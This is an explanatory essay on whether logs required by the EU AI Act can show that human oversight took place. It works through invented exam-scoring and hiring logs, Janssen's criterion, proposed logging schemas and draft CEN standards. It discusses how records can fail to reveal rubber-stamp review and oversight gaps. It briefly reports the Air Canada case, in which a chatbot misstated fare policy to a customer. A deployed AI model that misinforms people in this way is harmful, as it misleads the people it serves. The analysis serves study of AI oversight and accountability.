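# Whether the EU AI Act's automatic logs can show that human oversight took place

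## What the AI Act requires systems to log, and what a record of oversight would have to show

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with different parts taking effect on different dates. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, prohibiting a few practices, regulating most systems lightly or not at all, and setting its strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Examples of high-risk systems on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs for recruiters, scores exams, rates people's credit or identifies them remotely from their biometric data. Annex III of the Act lists uses of this kind. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in products covered by the older EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act does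 not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

The AI Act requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events while they run, and that people can oversee them. An organisation might want to use these logs to show a regulator, a court or a rejected applicant that a person looked at what the system produced. Whether it can do so depends first on what the law requires the logs to contain, which is less than several published summaries suggest.

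The Act divides responsibilities between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system or commissions it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer, bank, school or police force, uses the system under its own authority. This split is awkward for proving that oversight took place, because the provider decides what the system can record, while the deployer employs the people who oversee it.

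### The duty to log

The first paragraph of the logging rule, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. This is a requirement about capability, and so about design. The second paragraph adds that the capability must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and it lists three uses for which the recorded events must be relevant.

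The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change, after the system reaches the market, that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The logs must also help the provider with post-market monitoring, which means gathering experience from the system's use and correcting the faults it reveals. They must help the deployer to monitor how the system operates, too. Article 26(5), in the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer to do this in line with the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the supervising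 authority without undue delay, and suspend the system's use.

That list does not mention human oversight, and for most systems the Act does not specify which fields a log must contain. The log of a system that scores exam essays, for example, could contain the time of each run, the software version, a reference to each essay, the score and any error messages. From these, the provider could spot that scores had drifted after an update, and the school could notice that the system had begun to fail on handwritten scripts. The log would not record whether a teacher had read any of the essays, and this omission does not seem to breach Article 12(2).

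A record-keeping guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, supports a more generous reading. It links the third purpose, monitoring the system's operation, to a section headed "Human oversight". The guide is not legally binding, but the link makes sense because the Act expects an overseer to monitor the system's operation. The guide also lists the identity of the user or system that logged the event among the attributes that records commonly contain. If a teacher's click counts as an event, the log could include her name. But a log that helps a person monitor a system does not necessarily record that person's monitoring. The guide describes the listed attributes only as common, and Article 12(2) does not make them a minimum requirement.

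The Act prescribes minimum log contents for one kind of system. Article 12(3) requires remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database, to log, among other things, who verified the results. Summaries of the Act often extend this rule to high-risk systems in general. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* lists the identity of the people reviewing results among the mandatory logs for high-risk AI and cites Article 12(2), which contains no such item. A machine-written summary above DATUREX's *Art. 12 AI Act* says that high-risk systems in general log "the role of human oversight". An early summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, also machine-generated and then edited, mentions who verified the results without saying that the requirement applies only to biometric identification.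 The article's structure suggests that it does apply only there, because lawmakers would have had little reason to write the requirement out for a single category if the general paragraph already required every system to record its reviewers.

### The duty to make oversight possible

The oversight rules are in a separate article and mostly concern design. Article 14(1), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The aim, under Article 14(2), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures can vary with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to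 carry out, or do both.

Article 14(4) then requires the system to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide against using it in a given situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Finally, they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act defines as the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. The Act mentions this bias particularly for systems that supply information or recommendations for people to decide on, where the human decision is easiest to mistake for an independent one.

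The AI Act names a psychological tendency, automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The Act requires the system to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency, but does not require them to succeed in resisting it. Even awareness is hard to verify because it is a state of mind. A training certificate or an on-screen warning shows that somebody told the overseer about the danger, but not how she responded to the warning in practice.

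Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A junior clerk who may look at the result but may not change it does not have that authority. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures.

These provisions do not require anyone to look at every output. For most high-risk systems, a deployer could plausibly comply by having a trained person check a sample, watch for odd patterns and stop the system when it misbehaves. The exception is again remote biometric identification, where Article 14(5) generally forbids the deployer to act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Some other laws impose their own duty of human review.

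So a missing record of review does not necessarily mean that the Act was breached. If the log for an exam essay shows no review by a teacher, the school's rules may have required one that nobody did, the essay may have fallen outside the sample chosen for review, or a teacher may have read it on paper, where the software could not record it. An investigator could not tell from the log alone which of these happened. They would also need the school's rules on which outputs a person must check, and the Act's logging provisions do not cover those rules.

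Human involvement does not, however, change a system's classification as high-risk, according to a Commission draft of May 2026. On that view, the exam-scoring system stays high-risk even if a teacher signs off every mark, and the duties to log and to make oversight possible still apply.

### How long the logs last, and who can demand them

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law can change the period, and both articles mention data protection law in particular. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires of them.

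The phrase about control matters because the school may control few or none of the logs if the exam-scoring system runs on the provider's servers. What the school can show then depends on what the provider kept and will hand over. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs.

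The retention duty also covers only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. A paper form that the teacher signs is not such a log, and on a plain reading neither is an entry in a separate marks database, even if she changes scores there. The duty may therefore not cover the record that would best prove a review. The six-month minimum is short for a dispute. One can argue that the appropriate period for exam results lasts as long as students can appeal them, but the Act leaves that judgement, in the first instance, to the organisation holding the logs.

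Article 18 sets a ten-year retention period for documentation, which some accounts mistakenly apply to logs. The provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management system documentation, any decisions of the bodies that assessed the system, and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. These documents must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. Nine years on, an investigator could still learn how the provider meant people to oversee the system, but the logs of what happened on a given day could have been deleted more than eight years earlier.

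The authority that can ask for the logs depends on the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, existing product-safety authorities generally supervise AI in Annex I products, and financial supervisors cover the systems that banks and insurers use for their financial services. For policing, border management and the justice system, member states must designate their data protection authorities or bodies of comparable standing. The AI Office, part of the Commission, alone supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It has exclusive authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group.

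*Article 21*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, explicitly requires providers to give a competent authority access to the automatically generated logs under their control when it makes a reasoned request. Article 26 does not state the same duty for deployers, but it requires them to cooperate with the authorities, and Article 74 brings them under the general market surveillance powers of an older regulation, which include requests for information. An authority should therefore be able to get a school's logs, though less directly. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain information through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary.

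Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, gives the usual figure for fines for breaching a deployer's duties under Article 26, which is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, the cap is the lower of the two amounts. The fines apply to breaches of specific duties, such as when a deployer deletes its logs after two months or assigns oversight to somebody without the authority to act. Having no record of a person's review of a particular output does not by itself breach Articles 12, 19 or 26(6).

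### When the duties begin, and what the 2026 amendment changed

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems, which include exam scoring and recruitment, from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in Annex I products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The reason given in the preamble is that technical standards and national authorities were late. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

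The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the wording of the four central articles, 12, 14, 19 and 26. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows Articles 12, 14 and 19 unchanged. The amending regulation skips from Article 25 to Article 27, so it does not amend Article 26. Older commentary on what these articles require is therefore still usable if the reader corrects the dates.

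Some surrounding changes do affect how many logs will exist. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The preamble extends this exemption to new copies of the same type and model, provided the first copy was lawfully on the market before that date. A private college that buys an exam-scoring system in 2029 could therefore have no duty under the Act to keep its logs if an identical system went on sale in 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

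For Annex I products, the Commission may also limit particular requirements where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify by 2 August 2027 where this applies. It may limit Articles 12, 14 and 19, among others, but not Article 26. The amendment also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so that no organisation has to guarantee that any individual has a given level of knowledge, but the separate requirement that overseers be competent and trained still stands. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Article 26 and the design requirements, which may add more detail.

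### Six claims that a record might support

"Human oversight took place" is too vague to test against a record. A deployer could mean that someone was assigned to oversee the system, that someone clicked a button, or that someone thought hard about the case and would have said so if the system had been wrong. Each of these needs different evidence. Splitting the statement into six claims about a given output makes it easier to check which of them a record supports. The examples below suppose that a school has put a teacher in charge of overseeing its exam-scoring system.

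| Claim | A record that would support it |
|---|---|
| The deployer assigned an overseer | A dated letter naming the teacher as overseer for the spring exams |
| The overseer was able to change the result | Access settings under which her account could alter or withhold a score before its release |
| The system showed her the output | A log entry for the moment the essay's score appeared on her screen |
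| She responded to it | A log entry for her confirming, changing or rejecting that score |
| She examined the material behind it | Her comments on particular passages of the essay |
| She reached an independent judgement | Her own mark, with reasons, which she entered before the system revealed its score |

Assignment and the ability to change the result are standing arrangements. One letter and one set of permissions can cover thousands of essays, so they fit more naturally in personnel files and account settings than in an event log. These two claims are also the closest to what Article 26(2) requires of the deployer. Display, response and examination concern one essay at a time, and a system can log at least some traces of them if the provider builds it to do so. No event in the software corresponds to independent judgement, so a record can only make it more or less believable. A mark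 the teacher enters before seeing the system's score is strong evidence because she could not have copied the score, though she might still have skimmed the essay and guessed.

Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. If a teacher could confirm a whole class's scores with one button, the system would log a response to thirty scores, most of which may never have appeared on the screen. A teacher might also read every essay closely but lack permission to change any mark. When a teacher confirms a score, the entry is the same whether she considered the essay for ten minutes or deferred to the system's score, so the entry cannot reveal automation bias.

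Professional advice on evidence tends to focus on standing arrangements for oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. As evidence, it recommends a named reviewer, decision authority, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This evidence would be useful to the school if the system gave every essay the same mark, but much less useful on an ordinary day, when the scores look reasonable and the teacher agrees with all of them.

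## A hiring system's log and what could be added to it

Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of a CV-screening system. The software extracts structured information from the CVs and the job description, converts it into numerical form for comparison, scores each applicant and ranks them to produce a shortlist. Human resources staff then make the final decision. Any trace of human oversight in the log will probably come from this last stage.

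### An invented log, line by line

The log below is an invented example. A company is hiring a payroll accountant in March 2028, three months after the Act's duties begin to apply to recruitment systems. The company's software gives one applicant 41 points out of 100 and suggests rejection. A recruiter with the user ID HR-07 accepts the suggestion.

| Time | Event | Details in the log | Claim it supports |
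|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | CV received | Input reference CV-3187 | None |
| 09:14:05 | Score produced | CV-3187, model version 4.2, score 41, suggestion "reject" | None |
| 10:31:40 | Screen opened | Result page for CV-3187, user HR-07 | The system showed her the output |
| 10:31:46 | "Confirmed" clicked | CV-3187, user HR-07 | She responded to it |

The entries for the CV and the score support none of the six claims, because they come before any person appears in the log. An investigator would still need them to identify which output the recruiter later confirmed and which version of the software produced it.

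The "screen opened" entry supports the claim that the system showed her the output, provided the result page displays the score. If the score is behind a tab, the entry shows only that she opened the page. The user ID identifies an account rather than a person, so two recruiters who share a login would leave identical entries.

The "confirmed" entry is good evidence that someone using the account responded. It doesn't show that she could have changed the result, because a page with no other button would have produced the same entry. The six seconds between the two events are hardly enough to read a CV, which is evidence that she didn't examine the material during that visit, although she might have read a printed copy the day before. The log contains no evidence about whether the company had assigned her to oversee the system or whether she had formed her own view.

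This log already records more than Article 12(2) clearly requires. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding gaps in a company's compliance with the Act, interprets the Act as requiring a similar set of fields: system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags.

The log also doesn't record what followed the recruiter's click, so an investigator could not tell whether "Confirmed" led to a rejection letter or sent the file to a second recruiter. Corporate Compliance Insights' *What Workday Case Reveals About AI Hiring Records* draws lessons from an American lawsuit against the software company Workday. It advises employers and vendors to settle in their contracts whether they can connect the final employment action with the applicant, job, system version, configuration, input, output and time.

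Some writers would nevertheless accept the click as proof of oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a mechanism in which a person approves or rejects a proposed action and the system logs the decision, and calls this "precisely the 'meaningful human oversight' the Act envisions". *Traccia* (2026) presents a platform that turns system traces into compliance records. It similarly treats a record of the approval, the reviewers' identity and their comments as putting Article 14 into practice.

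These records connect a decision to a person, which helps a company know whom to ask. But Article 14 is about effective oversight, and the system can log an approval even when the oversight was very ineffective.

### Janssen's criterion

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes a way to identify questions that nobody can answer from a log, however carefully they read it. The paper is mainly about AI agents, which choose their own sequence of actions as they run, but the reasoning applies equally to a CV-screening system.

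Janssen starts with a determination, *D*, which is a yes-or-no finding of fact that a supervisor needs to make. The evidence, *E*, is the record the supervisor uses to try to make it. The determination can be answered from the record if some procedure *f* takes *E* and returns the correct truth value of *D* in every case within scope. If no such procedure exists, the truth of *D* is not a function of *E*.

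A simple way to apply this definition is to look for two situations that would produce the same record but have different answers. Suppose recruiters at one company can change any score, while recruiters at another can only confirm the scores. Both companies could produce the four-line log above, down to the second. Any procedure that used only the log would give the same answer for both companies and would be wrong about one of them. So no one can tell from the log alone whether the recruiter could change the result.

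Under Janssen's criterion, a determination of this kind can be made from a record only if the record contains two things, explicitly or in an equivalent form. The first is a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the legal category in question. In the hiring log, "HR-07" is only a string of characters. The typing would specify that HR-07 is a natural person to whom the company has assigned oversight under Article 26(2), and that clicking "confirmed" means deciding on the applicant rather than acknowledging that the file has arrived.

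The other is the relation the answer depends on, such as who had authority over what, which information came from where, or whether a permission was valid at the time. A log could correctly label HR-07 as an overseer and the score as a high-risk output without showing that this overseer had authority over this score.

Janssen applies the criterion to four determinations, one of which is "Was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether a person had the authority to intervene and "a usable intervention window at the decision point". An ordinary action log shows that the system took an action, but not whether anyone could have stopped it or how long they had to do so. Janssen's minimal addition is therefore a record of who had that authority at the decision point and the period in which they could use it.

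The time window matters in the hiring example. Suppose the software had emailed the rejection at 09:14:06, one second after it produced the score. The recruiter would then have opened the page more than an hour too late, and her click would have confirmed a rejection the software had already sent. The four-line log does not rule this out, because it has no entry for the email.

Another of Janssen's determinations is whether delegated authority was valid when someone used it. This depends on whether the authority had been granted and not revoked, covered the action, and was in force at that moment. For instance, the recruiter might have moved to another department a week earlier and kept her login. A letter appointing her as overseer in January would not prove that her authority was still valid when she clicked in March.

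The criterion covers only findings about particular events and how they relate to one another. Janssen excludes evaluative and statistical properties such as fairness, robustness and explainability. Four of the six claims about oversight (assignment, ability to change the result, display and response) fit this scope. Examination fits only if it means something observable, such as opening the CV file. Independent judgement does not seem to fit, because two recruiters with the same authority could perform the same actions in the same order and differ only in what they were thinking.

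A record must meet the criterion to answer such a question, but meeting it does not guarantee good evidence or good oversight. A record with the right structure may be incomplete or selective, or the company may have filled it in falsely. In Janssen's words, the criterion "buys legibility, not truthfulness". For example, the company's log could list the recruiter's permission to change scores even if her manager reversed every change she made. Tamper-evident storage would not help, because it would preserve the misleading entry as written.

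Janssen defines a bare log as one that records actions, their times and whether the system permitted them, without legal types or relations, and shows that such a log cannot answer questions that depend on types and relations. This is close to true by definition, so the criterion is informative only if real logs resemble the bare one. Janssen accepts that it may be trivial if companies' records already contain the missing information. The criterion allows an equivalent form, so the information could presumably come from several files. A company that kept dated copies of its access settings and appointment letters, and could match them to the log, might meet the criterion without changing the log.

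Janssen has planned an experiment to test the criterion. Three separate panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection and audit would receive the same cases from European enforcement actions on automated decisions. One panel would see only events, times and permissions. Another would also see a graph of where information came from, but without legal types. The last would see both the types and the relations. For each determination, participants would answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record", and Janssen would compare their answers with those of two independent coders.

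Janssen expects the panel with the fullest record to do best on questions that depend on a relation, and the panel with only the action log to resolve few or none of them. If those two panels performed about equally well, the criterion would be false or trivial in this setting. The July 2026 version reports no results because Janssen had not yet recruited participants. Even a clear success would show that experts can use such a record, but not that employers would fill it in accurately.

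### The interaction-trace schema

Janssen's criterion does not prescribe a format, but *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes one. The paper argues that logs usually concentrate on system-level events, such as inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, whereas many serious failures come from how people and systems work together. For example, a person may misunderstand what the system is for, or assume that somebody else is checking it. The paper calls system-level logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI share. Its proposed minimum schema has six elements.

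The first element, authority transitions, covers the points where the power to decide passes from one party to another. In hiring, this could be when the software finishes scoring and the decision passes to a recruiter. Declared versus observed system role compares what the system is supposed to do with what it does in practice. For example, an employer might describe the score as advice while every applicant below 45 points receives a rejection.

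Oversight checkpoints are the stages where a person is supposed to check the process before it continues. Final decision ownership identifies who is responsible for the outcome, which an employer could record as a name, a job title or both.

The remaining two elements, grounding signals and repair episodes, take their names from research on conversation. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026) describes grounding as how participants establish enough mutual understanding for their current purposes. Repair means finding and correcting misunderstandings. There would be a grounding signal if a hiring system listed the qualifications it treated as required for the job and the recruiter corrected the list. There would be a repair episode if the recruiter added a qualification that the system had missed on a CV.

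These two elements suit some systems better than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues use interviews with 16 designers, developers and AI practitioners to distinguish one-shot assistance, in which the user makes a request and corrects the output afterwards, from more interactive work. A CV-screening system that shows a score and waits for a click is close to the one-shot form. It would produce few grounding signals or repair episodes to log unless the provider redesigned the interface. The interviews also give reason for caution about systems that do produce long exchanges, because the user can still be left to do nearly all the work of noticing and fixing errors.

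The interaction-trace paper illustrates its schema with a synthetic hiring workflow and a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A synthetic workflow can show how the fields fit together, but not whether having them helps investigators reach better conclusions.

In the Air Canada case, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website in 2022 to ask about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, a traveller could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the claim and argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected that argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages,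 plus interest and fees.

The case illustrates two elements of the schema. The chatbot's declared role was presumably to help customers find information, but in practice its answer served as a statement of the airline's policy. The company also disputed who was responsible for the answer, a question that a field for decision ownership should settle in advance.

The case is much weaker support for the idea that fuller logs would help prove oversight. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, so the parties had a record of it, and the tribunal could decide who was responsible without an ownership field. The outcome also didn't depend on whether an employee had reviewed the answer before Moffatt relied on it.

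### The same click with more fields

The table below adds the six elements to the invented log to show what they contribute. The recruiter does exactly what she did before, and only the record is different. The entries and the wording of the fields are also invented.

| Element | Entry for CV-3187 | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Authority transition | 09:14:06: decision passes to HR-07, assigned overseer, who can confirm, change or withhold until 17:00 | The company assigned an overseer, and she was able to change the result |
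| Declared and observed role | Declared: advisory. Observed: suggestion took effect unchanged | None |
| Oversight checkpoint | 10:31:40: rejection on hold; page displays score, extracted profile and link to CV | The system showed her the output |
| Grounding signal | 10:31:44: HR-07 ticks "I understand the reasons for this score" | She examined the material, but only weakly |
| Repair episode | None | None |
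| Final decision owner | 10:31:46: HR-07, recruitment manager, releases the rejection | She responded to it |

The entry for the authority transition adds the most. The original log did not show whether the recruiter had permission to change the score or whether the rejection had already gone out. The fuller log shows that the overseer had three options and a deadline of 17:00, which are the authority and the time window that Janssen requires. If the entry is accurate, an investigator can conclude that she was able to intervene.

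If the recruiter were ill and the software sent the letter automatically at the 17:00 deadline, the log should show that nobody had decided. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of AI agents, treats the absence of the responsible person as a failure that the organisation's rules must provide for, perhaps with a substitute or a safe default. It also recommends that the record of a human decision include the person's identity and authority, the information they were shown, the decision, the time and any modifications.

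The field recording what information was in front of the recruiter would strengthen the claim that it was displayed to her. According to the checkpoint entry, the page contained the score, a profile and a link to the CV. The software extracts the profile from the CV, and this process is error-prone because applicants lay out their CVs in many ways. A recruiter who reads only the profile could miss a qualification that the software failed to extract. An entry recording that she opened the CV would therefore be more useful than the tick box, which she could tick without reading anything.

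The empty repair field could mean that the software read the CV correctly or that it made an error nobody noticed. Suppose instead that the applicant had listed an accounting qualification in a sidebar, the software had missed it, and the recruiter had added it, raising the score from 41 to 68. That entry would be strong evidence that she had examined the CV, because the qualification did not appear anywhere else. The schema therefore documents a review best when the recruiter finds a mistake. If she reads the whole CV and agrees with the software, the entries may be identical to those she would leave by clicking through without reading it.

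A different schema, proposed in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), has a similar limit. It records human overrides, which are meant as evidence of independent judgement, but Solozobov concedes that trace data alone cannot distinguish a substantive override from a ceremonial one. If so, the limit applies at least as much when a person agrees with the system.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examines traces of AI agents doing software, browser and customer-service work, and reports checkpoints with no recorded timing and validators whose independence can't be seen from the traces. The fuller hiring log includes times, but none of the six elements clearly covers whether the recruiter reports to a manager who has set a target for the number of applicants to reject.

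To support a claim of independent judgement, the employer would probably have to change the procedure as well as the log, so that the recruiter rates each CV before she sees the score, as in the exam example. That would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

### Is a richer log required, and is it worth the cost?

One objection to the schema is that Article 12 does not prescribe it. The best legal argument for the schema starts from one of the purposes the article sets for logs, identifying situations in which the system may present a risk. If recruiters approve every rejection without looking, applicants may suffer discrimination that a real review would have caught, and a log without human events would not help anyone discover this.

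That argument has some force, but it does not establish a duty to record six particular elements. Remote biometric identification is the only case in which lawmakers expressly required the log to identify the people who verified results. Janssen is more careful than the interaction-trace paper. He accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and relies mainly on Article 14, arguing that a record cannot be evidence of effective oversight if the relevant question cannot be answered from it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly says that the fuller records it proposes may help a provider demonstrate compliance with Articles 12 to 14, but that no regulation mandates them.

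Keeping more records than the law requires is useful in practice because someone may later ask whether anybody reviewed a given CV. Some voluntary standards already recommend such records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, under which audit logs for certain critical AI actions should include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome.

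A more practical objection is the engineering work required. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a start-up that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing applications built on language models. The tool helped the developers diagnose errors and covered part of Article 12, but the logs identified only the customer organisation, not the individual user. To identify the overseer, the company would have had to change its authentication and logging architecture. An employer that bought a hiring system built this way could not add the recruiter's ID to the provider's log by itself.

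Some fields also take far more staff time to record than others. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive record-keeping, in which software captures events automatically, from active record-keeping, in which people supply information that the software cannot capture, such as their reasons. Once the provider has built the feature, recording a recruiter's permissions takes none of her time. Typing a reason might take a minute per application, which would add up to about 333 hours a year for an employer with 20,000 applications.

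The employer doesn't need to collect everything for every applicant. Solozobov's schema has three tiers. The lightest has only the required fields, the middle one adds some context, and the fullest has all the fields. An employer could keep permissions and times for everyone and ask for written reasons on a sample of cases. This would help it notice if one recruiter never opened CVs, but it would do little for an applicant outside the sample who wanted to know whether anyone had read hers.

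Janssen predicts that adding volume to a log without adding types and relations will do less and less to answer the questions that remain. Nobody has tested this yet, but it is plausible in the hiring example. Recording every movement of the recruiter's mouse would take far more storage than one entry for her permissions, but it would not show whether she could have changed the score.

### Records about the overseer

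The log that shows whether a recruiter checked a CV also shows when she worked, how fast she was and how often she disagreed with the software. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for algorithmic systems and found evidence that employees resist practices introduced for accountability. They argue that such record-keeping reorganises the work it is supposed to document, an effect they call accountability capture.

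The idea comes from the researcher Philip Agre, who wrote in the 1990s about computers that track work in real time. He observed that people in such workplaces begin to "orient their activities towards the capture machinery". A recruiter who knows that her employer measures how long a CV stays open can open it and answer email for two minutes. The measurement is then worse evidence than it was before she knew about it, and the employer has monitored her without learning whether she read the CV.

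One reply is that overseers hold power over other people, and a rejected applicant has a legitimate interest in whether the recruiter used that power properly. This justifies keeping some record of the recruiter's decisions, but not using it to rank recruiters by speed. An employer could let only people who handle complaints and audits see the log, and agree with staff representatives that managers will not use it for appraisals. Such limits might also make the record more reliable, since recruiters would have less reason to change how they work just to look good in it.

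The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whichever purpose the employer chooses, because the company can tell who "HR-07" is, which makes the entries under that code the recruiter's personal data. The company must limit such data to what is necessary for its purpose. It can cite the AI Act to justify a log that the Act requires, but it would have to justify optional fields, such as a record of every scroll, on other grounds.

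These entries are also about the applicant, an overlap the EU Court of Justice addressed in Case C-579/21, *Pankki S*, in June 2023. A man who had been both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that other employees had viewed his customer data in 2013. He asked the bank who had viewed it, when and why. The bank refused to name the employees, arguing that their identities were their own personal data.

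The Court held that the GDPR entitled him to the dates and purposes of the consultations, but not generally to the names of employees who had acted under the bank's authority and on its instructions. He could obtain the names only if they were essential for him to exercise his rights effectively, and only if the employees' own rights and freedoms were taken into account.

The recruiter consults the applicant's data in much the same way when she opens the result page for CV-3187. On the Court's reasoning, the applicant could ask on which dates staff consulted it and for what purpose, but the employer would normally not have to name the recruiter. If the rejection went out on 12 March and nobody opened his file until 14 March, he has good reason to doubt that a person made the decision.

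The ruling does not settle whether the applicant could obtain the recruiter's name to show that she lacked the authority to change the result. The employer could often avoid the problem by disclosing her role and permissions instead. The log could also hold a code in place of her name, with the key in a separate file. The applicant's right of access does not limit what a supervisory authority may demand under its own powers. The recruiter can ask for the entries about herself, which would help her if the company blamed her for a rejection that the software had sent before she opened the page.

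## The draft European standards on logging and human oversight

Article 12 does not list the fields that a hiring system's log must contain, so the provider has to choose them. A provider that wants to be confident in its choice will probably follow a harmonised standard once one exists. Harmonised standards are technical documents that standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, is writing those for the AI Act.

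### How a standard makes a general duty checkable

In February 2026, the European Commission explained the legal effect of harmonised standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Once the standards bodies finish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to show in some other way that it complies.

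Two inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether people can oversee a hiring system "effectively", as Article 14 requires. They would be less likely to disagree about whether the software stores a user ID each time somebody changes a score. Precise requirements like this better fit the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, under which the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.

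Under the same checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of a business. It is therefore easier for a standard to require a button for changing scores than to require that a recruiter have enough time to read CVs. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers Articles 12 and 14 but not Article 26. An employer that buys a system built to the standards gets no presumption that it assigned a competent overseer or that the overseer reviewed anything.

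The wording will still affect what employers can prove. A provider usually sells the same product to many employers. If the standard doesn't require a record of who confirmed a score, many providers will probably leave it out to save work, and their customers may be unable to add it.

### Events and purposes in the logging draft

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers logging. CEN submitted it to its members for comment in May 2026.

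The draft defines an event broadly, as a change of state of any type or a change in a particular set of circumstances. A recruiter opening a result page would fit this definition, and so would her click on "Confirmed". A note extends the definition to an expected change that does not occur, which could help to prove that a review was missed. If an employer expects a recruiter to decide by 17:00 and nobody does, the log could record that as an event. Without that entry, an investigator would find only a gap, which could also mean that the logging had failed.

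The draft's examples of events, however, are all technical. They include changes in sensor readings and other inputs, accuracy, use of computing resources, security status, and data quality. None is a person checking an output. An earlier version may have been broader. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the German electrotechnical association's account of the December 2025 draft, mentions changes to external factors such as users or the environment. The list in the May 2026 draft has no such category. It is not exhaustive, so a provider may also log human actions, but none of the examples would prompt it to do so.

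The draft's purposes for logging closely follow those in Article 12(2), with an addition for remote biometric identification. Neither list includes proving that a person reviewed an output.

Clause 5.5.6, on events that support deployers in monitoring, may be the most relevant to an employer. The public sample of the draft gives only the clause's title, which doesn't show whether those events include a reviewer's actions. The contents page lists the next clause as starting on the same page, so 5.5.6 is short.

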